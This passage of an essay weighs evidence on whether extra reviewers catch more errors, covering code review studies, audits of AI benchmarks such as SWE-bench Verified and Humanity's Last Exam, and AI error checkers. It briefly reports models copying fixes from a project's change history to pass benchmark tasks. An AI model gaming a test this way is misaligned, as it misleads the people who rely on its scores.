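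Even that is uncertain, because some pieces of code had far more defects than others, and 88 inspections divided among seven arrangements leave few for each. If each reviewer finds 30% of errors independently, going from two reviewers to four raises the detection rate from 51% to 76%. An improvement that large might well have shown up at Lucent, but one of five or ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

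If the extra inspectors really did add little, laziness is not the most likely reason. Each person listed the problems they had found on a form before the meeting, and people loaf less when others can see their individual work. Extra inspectors could also work hard and still add little if they missed the same defects as everyone else. Longer preparation was only weakly correlated with finding more defects (0.26), and even that is hard to interpret because finding defects itself takes time.

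Porter and colleagues concluded that companies should look for better ways of reading code instead of rearranging the teams. That fits the security experiment in *Less is More*, where telling developers what to look for greatly raised their detection rates.

### One reviewer or two

Modern code review is much less formal than an inspection and usually involves fewer people. Meta and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, normally require only one approval.

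Bavota and Russo, in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, studied about 87,000 changes to three open-source projects: part of the Android operating system, the office software LibreOffice, and Scilab, a program for numerical computing. To find which changes had introduced bugs, they took each change that fixed a bug and found the earlier change that had last touched the lines it altered. They counted that earlier change as buggy.

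Unreviewed changes were more likely to be buggy in all three projects. In LibreOffice, about 6% of unreviewed changes caused a bug, compared with 3% of reviewed ones. The reviewed changes were slightly larger on average, which should have made them more likely to contain bugs, so size doesn't explain the difference.

Among the reviewed changes, Bavota and Russo compared the average number of reviewers:

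| Project | Changes that caused no bug | Changes that caused a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 4.15 | 4.28 |
| LibreOffice | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Scilab | 1.22 | 1.06 |

In LibreOffice and Scilab, the buggy changes had slightly fewer reviewers. In Android there was no significant difference, though only 81 of the reviewed changes there were buggy.

An average of 1.08 reviewers means that at least 92% of LibreOffice's buggy changes had exactly one reviewer. So in LibreOffice, the comparison is mostly between one reviewer and two, while Android changes typically had four. The formula for independent reviewers predicts roughly this pattern, since a second reviewer adds much more than a fifth reviewer does, but the projects also differ in many other ways.

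The difference in LibreOffice is too large for the extra reviewers alone to be a believable explanation. If 8% of the buggy changes and 21% of the others had more than one reviewer, which fits the published figures, then about 1.1% of the changes with several reviewers caused bugs, compared with 3.2% of those with one. To produce that difference, the extra reviewers would have had to catch about two thirds of the bugs that the first reviewer missed. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found only about 30% of the major errors. The LibreOffice changes with several reviewers probably had fewer bugs to begin with.

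Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, looked at 28,127 reviews from Mozilla in 2013 and concluded that 54% had missed a bug. This is a poor estimate of how often reviewers fail. Mozilla's bug tracker also holds requests for new features, and the researchers could not separate these from real bugs, so they treated every later change as a fix. Bavota and Russo counted only entries marked as bugs that had been fixed. It is also very unlikely that Mozilla's reviewers were ten or twenty times worse than LibreOffice's. The 54% may still be useful for comparing one review with another.

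Reviews at Mozilla missed fewer bugs when more developers had commented on the problem or the proposed change. They usually missed more when more people were on the CC list and so received copies of the discussion. These correlations don't prove that commenters improve reviews or that people who could comment but don't make them worse. Developers join a CC list for various reasons, such as having reported the bug or wanting it fixed, and a problem that many people follow may simply be hard.

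Reviewers with more requests waiting also missed more bugs. This points to a possible drawback of adding reviewers that would not show up in a study of single documents. If a company asks for two reviewers on every change instead of one, its staff have twice as many reviews to do, and each person may do them worse even if nobody feels less responsible.

### Risky changes attract more reviewers

Kononenko and colleagues also found that in some of their data, reviewers missed more bugs when they wrote more comments. This is probably because complicated or badly written changes get more comments and also have more bugs, rather than because commenting makes people overlook bugs.

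The same problem, which statisticians call confounding, affects every study that compares changes with few and many reviewers. Suppose that 5% of simple changes and 30% of risky ones contain a bug before review, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it. A team sends simple changes to one reviewer and risky ones to two, who miss bugs independently. The reviewers let through a bug in 3.5% of the simple changes and 14.7% of the risky ones. The second reviewer helps, because with only one, 21% of the risky changes would cause a bug. But the records would show that changes with two reviewers cause bugs about four times as often as changes with one.

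Confounding can also make extra reviewers seem more effective than they are. If programmers write urgent fixes late at night and send them to whoever is still awake, the changes with one reviewer will be the worst ones. Researchers try to adjust for factors such as the size of a change and the author's experience, but records rarely show that the author was tired, or asked a second colleague to look because the change worried them.

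*Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) shows that the adjusted results can be fragile. An influential study by McIntosh and colleagues had linked low participation in review to more defects after release. Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same data from Qt, a large open-source project, and then on six releases of Google's Chrome browser.

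Review measures seemed to predict defects in one release but not in another, and the results depended heavily on which other measures the researchers included. For example, hurried reviews were one of the strongest predictors of defects in McIntosh's analysis of Qt 5.1, but had no significant link to defects when Krutauz and colleagues analysed the same release. Their models of Chrome explained almost as much of the variation in defects without the review measures (49% to 60%) as with them (51% to 61%). The number of past defects and the number of people who had written the code were much better predictors.

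Parts of the program with many past defects also tended to have more reviewers, more changes approved only by their own authors, and more changes that nobody had discussed. This is partly because busy parts of a program have more of all these things, so the link between reviewers and defects doesn't show that adding reviewers causes defects.

Review may still be useful. Chrome requires a review of every change, so its records can't show what would happen without one. And if good reviewers reduce the defects in a risky part of the program to an ordinary number, this kind of analysis won't detect their effect. The replication is mainly a reason to distrust any single study that links more reviewing to slightly fewer or slightly more bugs.

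In *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues applied McIntosh's measures to about 20,000 changes to phone software at Sony Mobile. Discussion length, review time and how often authors approved their own changes didn't help predict defects. The study didn't measure the number of reviewers, so its results don't show whether adding people helps.

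Two new measures correlated with defects, which were more common in parts of the software where authors were more often the only people to test their own changes, and less common where authors revised their changes more during review. Of the senior developers who gave an opinion, 87% agreed that being the only person to test your own change may lead to biased testing, but that deadlines and the difficulty of setting up tests make it tempting.

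One engineer at Sony Mobile also explained why the length of written discussions might mean little. His team held regular review meetings, where they could speak Japanese and go through complicated changes more easily than on the website. AI laboratories probably have the same problem. If two people settle a doubt about a chart over lunch, a later count of the document's comments will make it look as if nobody checked.

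### A named reviewer at Meta

Programmers at Meta can ask a group to review a change. They often do this because they don't know who would be the best reviewer or don't mind who does it. Meta's engineers suspected that the bystander effect was slowing these reviews.

Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested this in a randomised experiment on about 12,500 code authors. For half of them, Meta's software assigned a named reviewer whenever they had asked only a team for a review, while team requests from the rest worked as before. The software rated colleagues largely on how much time they had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they were usually asked to do, then picked one of the top three at random.

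Adding a named reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%. This includes time spent waiting for a reviewer but excludes time the author spends rewriting the change. Reviewers did not spend significantly less time looking at each change, so there was no sign that they had rushed. One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other reviews, but the researchers found no significant slowdown in those reviews.

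Meta assigned authors at random, so easier changes or more popular authors can't explain the result. The result is therefore much stronger evidence than the studies of bugs in open-source projects, and it comes from people doing their real jobs. It shows that responsibility matters even if the number of people who could respond stays almost the same.

The bystander effect may not have been the whole reason, because the software named somebody who probably knew the author's work. Before that, the request might have sat unanswered because most of the team didn't understand the code, not because they were leaving it to each other. Meta could have separated these explanations by naming a random team member in some cases and a well-matched one in others.

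The experiment also didn't measure errors. A reviewer who starts sooner and spends the same time on a change may find the same bugs, more because they feel responsible, or fewer because a more knowledgeable colleague would otherwise have taken the request. Viewing time isn't enough to tell which happened, because someone can look at an incorrect bar on a chart for a minute while thinking about the colour scheme.

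A delay in review matters less for code than for a launch presentation. At Meta, a change can't go into the product until somebody accepts it, so an ignored group request delays the change but doesn't let it through unreviewed. A livestream starts on schedule even if nobody has reviewed the slides. If group requests slow slide reviews by the same proportion, some slides may get no review at all.

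### Volunteers at Firefox

Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, did look at errors, and their result seems to favour group requests. They studied 66,318 changes to Firefox, mostly from the two years before March 2025. About 63% of the changes started with requests to named reviewers only, 33% with group requests only, and the rest with both.

Kucera and colleagues measured quality by regressions, which are bugs that break something that used to work. Mozilla tracks these and had linked 25.6% of the changes to at least one. After adjusting for the size and type of the change, the author's experience, the team and other factors, they found that the odds of a regression were 30% lower after a group request (odds ratio 0.70). For a change that would otherwise have a 25.6% chance of causing a regression, that would mean a chance of about 19%.

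This is the opposite of what we would expect if sharing responsibility made reviewers careless, but a group request at Firefox rarely means that a group reviews the change. Changes had an average of 1.16 completed reviews whether the author asked a group or an individual, so at least 84% of them had only one. The study therefore compares reviewers picked by the author with reviewers who volunteered from a group.

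Once a volunteer starts, they are in much the same position as a named reviewer. Some Firefox teams delete the group request when a member takes it up, so that nobody else spends time on the change. Any diffusion of responsibility would therefore mostly happen before the review begins, while everyone waits for someone else to volunteer. There was little sign of such waiting either, since reviewers accepted changes about three and a half hours sooner after a group request. That difference was negligible compared with the effects of factors such as how often the author had to revise the change.

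The number of reviewers also made no measurable difference to regressions (odds ratio 1.01). This is weak evidence against adding reviewers, because few changes had more than one reviewer and those changes may have been riskier.

Kucera and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for their main result is that volunteers are better suited to reviewing a change than the people its author picks. A volunteer can choose a change they understand and have time for, while an author may keep asking the same overworked expert. Nine senior Mozilla developers who discussed the findings or answered a survey gave this explanation some support. Several said that group requests spread the work more evenly and help authors who don't know whom to ask. The explanation would also fit the earlier finding that Mozilla reviewers with long queues miss more bugs.

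The researchers tested several other explanations. Group requests did not lead to noticeably more discussion, and differences between employees and outside contributors were too small to explain the result. The researchers also note that teams that rarely use group requests may happen to work on buggier parts of Firefox. They included the team in their model, which should have removed some of this effect, but teams also do different kinds of work from month to month.

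The most serious problem is that authors usually decided which kind of request to make. Someone who has written a delicate change may ask the one person who understands that part of the browser to review it, and send routine changes to the group. Named reviewers would then get the changes most likely to cause regressions, and would look worse even if they were better at finding bugs. Authors with a better record of getting changes accepted made slightly more requests to named reviewers, although that record was unrelated to regressions.

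The records may also leave out some of the failures that diffusion of responsibility would cause. Kucera and colleagues excluded changes that the author had abandoned and changes that nobody had reviewed, so a change would be missing from the data if a whole group ignored the request until the author gave up. This probably didn't happen often, since changes with group requests weren't more likely to remain unfinished. But an author whose group request got no answer could also have asked a named colleague. The researchers classified each change by its first request, so they would still have counted this one as a group request.

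### Fitting the two results together

The findings from Meta's experiment and the Firefox study can both be true because the studies compared different things. Meta added a named reviewer to a group request and measured review time, while Kucera and colleagues compared group requests with requests to named reviewers alone and measured regressions. Naming a reviewer could easily make reviews faster even if volunteers from a group find more bugs.

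The two studies' findings on speed seem to conflict, since naming a reviewer made little difference at Firefox. This may be because Firefox authors choose the named reviewer themselves and may choose someone busy. At Meta, the rest of the team could still take over if the named reviewer didn't respond. Naming a person may therefore work best alongside a group request, though neither study tested this directly.

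The Meta experiment is good evidence that named responsibility makes reviews faster. There is no comparable experiment here on whether it makes them more accurate, and the Firefox study gives a modest reason to doubt that it does. Mozilla could find out fairly easily by randomizing, as Meta did, between a group request and a named reviewer when an author has no strong preference, and then counting the regressions. If the true difference is as large as the one Kucera and colleagues estimated, about 1,400 changes would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Firefox gets that many in a little over two weeks, although the regressions would take longer to appear.

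## What happened when several experts reviewed AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks come closer than code review records to showing what share of errors reviewers catch. For one well-known benchmark, OpenAI published the number of faulty tasks the first reviewers removed, and engineers later searched some of the remaining tasks for faulty ones those reviewers had missed.

A benchmark is a set of tasks, called items, for scoring AI models. In a question-and-answer benchmark, each item has a question and an answer key, which is the answer counted as correct. In a coding benchmark, each item has a problem description and tests, which are short programs that run the model's code and check what it does. A model can get no credit for a correct solution if the key is wrong or the tests are unfair, and it can get credit for code that doesn't work if the tests are too lenient.

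### Three developers on each coding task

The badly drawn chart at GPT-5's launch showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of tasks from the older benchmark SWE-bench. The tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report and the project's code, and has to fix the bug without seeing the tests used to check its fix. The project's programmers wrote those tests for their own fix, so a different fix may fail them even if it works.

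OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that an option called "copy" did nothing. The test passes only if the program displays a warning in one exact wording. The project's developers chose that wording in a discussion the model can't see, so a model is very unlikely to match it.

To remove tasks like this, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers who knew Python and had passed an entry test. They screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague, and again on whether its tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, which counted as severe, or reported another major problem.

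The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and released 500 of the remaining 539 or so as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the old one. The new benchmark had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

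The review was well designed. The developers worked separately, so nobody could be reassured by a colleague's approval, and each answered two specific questions about each task. Several experts should be most likely to catch obvious faults under conditions like these.

### What the developers missed

Eighteen months later, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

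In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only a particular way of writing the fix. One task is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmers happened to create but the task description never mentions, and fail immediately if no function has that name.

In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, checking for things the description hadn't asked for. In one example from SymPy, an algebra program, the developers had fixed three separate problems in one function at the same time. The task describes only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. The remaining seven flawed tasks had other faults.

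Both examples are obvious once somebody points them out, because anyone can search the description for `get_annotation` and see that it isn't there. One of the two questions put to the developers in 2024 was about unfair tests, so a lack of instruction can't explain why they missed such faults. Perhaps it is hard to imagine other solutions after reading one that works, and a function name looks natural when it is already in the code.

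### How much the second and third reviewers added

If 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, the error rate was at least 16%. This may reflect a failure of review, but the detection rate also depends on how many flawed tasks the developers removed.

Of every 100 tasks screened, the developers removed 68.3 and kept 31.7. About 16.4% of the tasks they kept, or 5.2 tasks, were flawed. If every removed task really was flawed, the three developers together caught 68.3 of 73.5 flawed tasks, or 93%.

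By the formula for independent reviewers, each developer must then have found about 59%. At that rate, other team sizes would have given these results, still assuming that OpenAI removed a task after a single severe flag:

| Developers per task | Flawed tasks left among the 1,699 | Flawed share of the tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 516 | 53% |
| 2 | 214 | 32% |
| 3 | 88 | 16% |
| 4 | 37 | 8% |
| 6 | 6 | 1% |

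If only one developer had checked each task, more than half of the resulting benchmark would have been flawed. This strongly supports the view that more reviewers catch more errors, and the evidence comes from AI evaluations rather than medical papers or simulated chemical plants. The 59% detection rate is about twice the reviewers' rate in the *BMJ* trial, perhaps because the developers knew exactly which two faults to look for.

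The table probably overstates how much the second and third developers added, though. If the three developers tended to miss the same flaws, each must have found more than 59% alone, and as much as 93% if they always missed the same ones. OpenAI published each developer's ratings, so researchers could settle this by counting how many tasks one, two or all three developers flagged.

The 93% is also uncertain, because OpenAI admitted that removing a task after a single severe flag was probably overzealous. If a third of the removed tasks were fine, the team's detection rate would fall to about 90% and each developer's to about 53%, so even many false alarms would not change the results much.

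OpenAI also didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 consistently solved those, their tests can't be impossible to pass, but some may be so lenient that a wrong fix passes. A model may also pass an unfair test because the original fix was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning included details from the project's release notes. Any flawed tasks among the 362 would lower the developers' detection rate further.

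The engineers in 2026 may have used a stricter standard, which would make the developers look worse than they were. In 2024, a rating of 1 meant that a task had a minor problem but stayed in the benchmark. A developer may have noticed flaws in some of the 82 tasks and considered them unimportant. Knowing that a strong model has repeatedly failed a task can also make a small ambiguity look serious. If this happened often, the developers' true detection rate by the 2024 standard could be above 93%.

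### More people, and a hint

OpenAI gave the six engineers tasks that a capable model kept failing, so the larger number of reviewers may not explain why they found flaws that three developers had missed. The 138 tasks OpenAI chose contained 82 flawed ones, more than three times the roughly 23 expected in a random sample if 16.4% of the benchmark was flawed.

OpenAI could have separated the two effects by giving some engineers a random sample of tasks, or by comparing what the first three engineers found on each task with what all six found. As it stands, the audit shows that three good reviewers left serious flaws in place, but it doesn't show that six would have removed them in 2024.

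Whether 16% is a lot depends on how good the models are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low". When GPT-4o failed two thirds of the tasks in 2024, most of those failures probably came from the model's mistakes rather than flaws in the tasks. By February 2026, the best model failed only 19.1%, not much more than the share of tasks that were flawed. Those flaws could now account for a large part of what models still got wrong, though models did pass some of the flawed tasks.

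### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July it withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first examined the tasks, their tests and models' attempts to solve them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, and escalated disagreements. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34%.

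The engineers may have found 49 broken tasks that the first method missed, or they may have been quicker to call a task broken. There is no list of correct answers to check which is true. The filter had also flagged every task they reviewed, and if they knew that, they had reason to expect a fault in each one. Adding some tasks that the filter had not flagged would have shown how often engineers call a good task broken, and how many flaws remain among the other 445.

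People and AI agents disagreed most about tests that are too lenient. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' figure was 4.1%. The difference matters because lenient tests make models look better than they are, and they are hard to find by searching through models' failures, since a model that wrongly passes a test isn't listed as failing it.

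Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for a different reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company found some models copying the solution from the project's change history instead of working it out. Ten people could read a task's description and tests without noticing this problem, because it only shows up when a model attempts the task. That fits the view that reviewers miss the same errors, and the remedy is to watch some attempts rather than add more reviewers.

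OpenAI attributes many of the flaws in both benchmarks to where the tasks came from. Programmers wrote the bug reports and tests for colleagues who could ask each other questions, so the descriptions didn't need to contain everything the tests require. Reviewers then had to find faults in most of the material, which is much harder than finding an occasional mistake in a good draft. Even with a 93% detection rate, 16% of the tasks that passed review were flawed, because about three quarters had been flawed before review. If only 10% had been, the same rate would have left less than 1%.

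### Humanity's Last Exam

The instructions given to reviewers of another prominent benchmark made some errors very hard to catch. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields. Experts around the world wrote the questions, competing for shares of a $500,000 prize pool. A question could go forward only if leading AI models failed to answer it.

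The questions that stumped the models went through two rounds of review. In the first, reviewers with graduate training in the subject scored each question and suggested improvements to its author. In the second, the organisers and expert reviewers decided which questions to accept. Reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

The rule is understandable, because reviewing 2,500 questions takes about 210 hours at five minutes each and 5,000 hours at two hours each, and the organisers also had to review many questions they later rejected. But a person can rarely check a question in five minutes if the best AI models can't answer it. Reviewers could judge whether a question was clear, difficult and in the right format, but they had to trust the author's answer.

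FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, later checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined AI analysis with human review.

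Phan and colleagues, who made the benchmark, responded with their own check. They estimate that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of all the questions, and to about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. They have an interest in a low number, but most of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from how they counted. If one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, their figure rises to 25%, almost the bottom of FutureHouse's range. The two groups also checked slightly different sets of questions, and an answer contradicted by a paper isn't quite the same as one disputed by an expert. Some questions may have no settled answer. Neither group would be wrong about those, but they still don't belong in an exam that allows only one correct answer per question.

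All of these estimates are much too high for a benchmark on which laboratories compete over a few percentage points. The case mainly supports the view that reviewers miss the same errors. Under the five-minute rule, a fourth reviewer would have skipped the same long calculations as the first three. Some reviewers may also have relaxed because a second round was coming, but the rule alone explains the errors well enough.

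### Why hard benchmarks collect errors

Questions were included only if models failed them, which probably raised the error rate before any reviewer saw the questions. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the model is right and the answer key is wrong, and the filter keeps both kinds of question.

For example, suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have the wrong answer key. Models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, so the filter discards 760 and keeps 190. If the models' answers never match a wrong key, all 50 faulty questions get through. The filter alone has then raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%, and reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 50 to bring it back to 5%.

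The prize money may have made this worse, because it is much easier to defeat the best models with a vague or mistaken question than with a sound one. Even an honest author who tries twenty questions and submits the three that the models appeared to get wrong will tend to select questions that contain the author's own mistakes.

The same effect helped OpenAI find flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Questions that models fail are a good place to look for errors, so building a benchmark from them is risky unless someone checks the answers carefully. The effect gets stronger as models improve, because they solve more of the sound questions and the faulty ones make up a larger share of those they still fail.

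### Repairing the exam

In February 2026, researchers mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts assessed every question, answer and explanation, and several AI models attempted each question repeatedly. The team's own experts then made the final decision. Two separate groups of experts proposed repairs to the flawed questions that seemed fixable.

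Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed without changes. The team revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The remaining 73% were not all necessarily wrong, because the team accepted a question unchanged only if it saw no serious ambiguity, and marked one as uncertain when experts couldn't agree or when nobody available knew the subject well enough. Some revisions may also have been to explanations or formatting, with little effect on a model's score.

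The score changes give a rough estimate of how many questions had serious errors. The eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those flawed questions, and the same questions were scored before and after correction, the flawed questions make up about a quarter of the exam. That is between the estimates of 18% and 29%, although those covered only some subjects.

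There is some risk of circularity because the team used models' answers to help flag suspicious questions, then measured models' scores on the revised benchmark. If the experts were slightly too willing to believe the models, scores would rise even where the original answer was right. Humans made the final decisions, which reduces this risk, but automation bias could still have influenced them.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports even larger corrections. Experts reviewed 152 apparent model failures on three physics benchmarks built from public sources, and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grading program and only four to the model. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, corrections raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79% and that of Claude Fable 5 from 47% to 76%.

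On two of the three public-source benchmarks, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the faults were in the grading. Both use fixed rules to compare a model's answer with the key, which can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Even a large team of experts won't find these errors by reviewing the questions, because the questions may be good. Someone has to read the rejected answers. Reading some accepted answers would also be worthwhile, since an audit of failures alone can only raise a model's score.

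### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow.

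A month later, Epoch AI released a corrected version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Since 338 problems remain, there must have been 350 originally, so 42% were corrected or removed. Errors were about as common in the research-level problems (19 of 50) as in the easier ones (128 of 300). If checking became less reliable as problems got harder, we would expect a clearly higher error rate in the research-level problems, though 50 problems are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

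FrontierMath also had far fewer readers than the other benchmarks. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private so that models can't learn the answers in training, and has published only twelve. The thousands of mathematicians who might have spotted a wrong answer never saw the rest. This may partly support Raymond's argument for large crowds, but Humanity's Last Exam was public and had many errors too. For both benchmarks, confirming an answer meant solving a very hard problem again, and an extra reviewer helps only if they are willing and able to do that.

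## Whether automated checkers help more than extra people

Willing and able reviewers get harder to find as the amount of work grows. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, have roughly doubled in two years. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) says that people can't review code as fast as AI agents produce it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could get worse in science. Overloaded reviewers judge papers less accurately, so acceptance depends more on luck. That encourages people to submit weak papers, which overloads the reviewers further.

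Some people conclude that the next reviewer a team adds should be a program. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that a coding agent can take in a whole file, its tests and its history at once, and works as carefully late on a Sunday night as on a Monday morning. That consistency could be an advantage, since Altman blamed tiredness for the errors in the GPT-5 charts. But automated checkers differ enormously in which errors they can find.

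### Fixed rules

A fixed-rule checker looks for mistakes that a programmer has described in advance. For a bar chart that starts at zero, it could divide each bar's height by its label and check that the result is the same for every bar. This rule would have flagged both faulty GPT-5 charts. But the deception slide would have passed if its designer had drawn GPT-5's bar at the right height for the wrong number, 50.0%. Catching that error would take a second rule that compares every number on the slides with the test results.

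Reference checkers such as RefChecker have the same limitation. They can detect citations of nonexistent papers, but looking up a title won't show whether a real paper contradicts the sentence citing it.

Software companies have long used static analysers, which search code for known patterns of error without running it but raise many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt at one company to filter these alarms with language models. The best method classified 93% to 94% of the warnings correctly, enough to replace at least one round of human checking. But it could only sort the warnings it received, so it couldn't find bugs that the analyser's rules didn't cover.

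### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean takes a mathematical claim and its proof, both written in a formal language, and checks that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. It checks the last step of a very long proof as strictly as the first, which few human readers could manage.

The proof checker Lean can't confirm that a formal claim means the same thing as the claim in the paper. Suppose the paper's claim is that a program sorts any list of numbers, but the formal version requires only that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Lean would accept a correct proof of the formal version, even though it leaves out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

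A person still has to compare the two claims, but that usually takes much less work than checking the proof. The bigger limitation for an AI laboratory is that most of a launch presentation or system card consists of measurements and descriptions, which have no proof to check.

### Language models looking for errors in papers

Language models can look for errors that nobody has described in advance. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs in code, was a prominent early example in 2024. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test in which models found the deliberately inserted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. The models and the tests have improved a lot since then.

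In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues seeded 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning. The errors ranged from small changes in a number to percentages that added up to more than 100%. Each altered copy contained four errors, except for one paper that had too few equations for the mathematical ones. Twelve AI systems reviewed the altered copies and an unaltered copy of each paper, which made it possible to count false alarms.

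When the prompt only asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two small models that other researchers had trained for reviewing found less than 3%. Knowing that an AI reviewed something is therefore about as informative as knowing that several people did.

Instructions also made a large difference, as they did for the human developers in *Less is More*. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 29% of the astrophysics errors with the simple request. A 471-word prompt listing four kinds of error to look for raised this to 53%, and nearly 6,000 words of instructions raised it to 61%. The agent wrote 21 programs to check calculations with the longest prompt and none with the simple request, although it had the same tools both times.

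Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, had the highest detection rate on the astrophysics papers, 71%. It retrieves cited papers and runs calculations to check claims. Its specialised checks missed wrong numbers and citations mainly because it had never selected those statements for checking. So even a program that doesn't tire and can do the arithmetic perfectly can miss an error because it is checking other statements.

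Nguyen and colleagues seeded errors in papers from eight fields. Their best result was also close to 72%, from GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview (a University of Chicago lab's system, not OpenAI's). It found 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of surface errors, such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to eliminate obvious mistakes. Some of the surface errors may not have been real errors, though. When the researchers checked 40 seeded errors by hand, they judged only 33 clearly valid, and changed numbers were one of the main sources of doubt.

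In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) seeded 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system found 71. Litvak had made these errors harder after the models found nearly all of his first set, so the 71% partly reflects that choice. It also doesn't show that models are more than twice as good as the human reviewers who found 30% of the errors in the *BMJ* trial, because the papers and errors were different.

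Seven of Litvak's errors were not found by any system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A missing statement is harder to notice than a wrong number because the reader has to remember that it should be there. A system card that leaves out an important safety test might get past AI reviewers in the same way.

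### Real bugs in code

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing artificial errors by collecting 1,000 changes to open-source programs that contained real bugs. In half the cases, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change became part of the program, and in the other half, somebody found it afterwards. The researchers gave AI agents the original changes without telling them about the bugs.

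The best agent used Claude Opus 5. Its first five comments identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is strong evidence that an AI reviewer adds something to human review. The gap suggests that people and the agent tend to miss the same bugs, though the overlap is far too small to make the agent useless.

Combining these figures gives a detection rate of 71.9% for the agent, 50% for people, and 82.1% for both together. The 50% results from how Yang and colleagues chose the bugs, so it doesn't show that the agent is better than a human reviewer. They also didn't ask a second person to review the same changes. Another competent developer might also have found many of the bugs that the first reviewer missed, but would probably have taken longer or cost more than the agent, which averaged ten minutes and about $3.

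The agents' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 changes from a large company. Only 23% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the open-source bugs. Finding the rest required knowledge of other parts of the program or of how it behaved when running. An AI reviewing a system card would have a similar problem with a quotation credited to the wrong model, unless it could search the original conversations.

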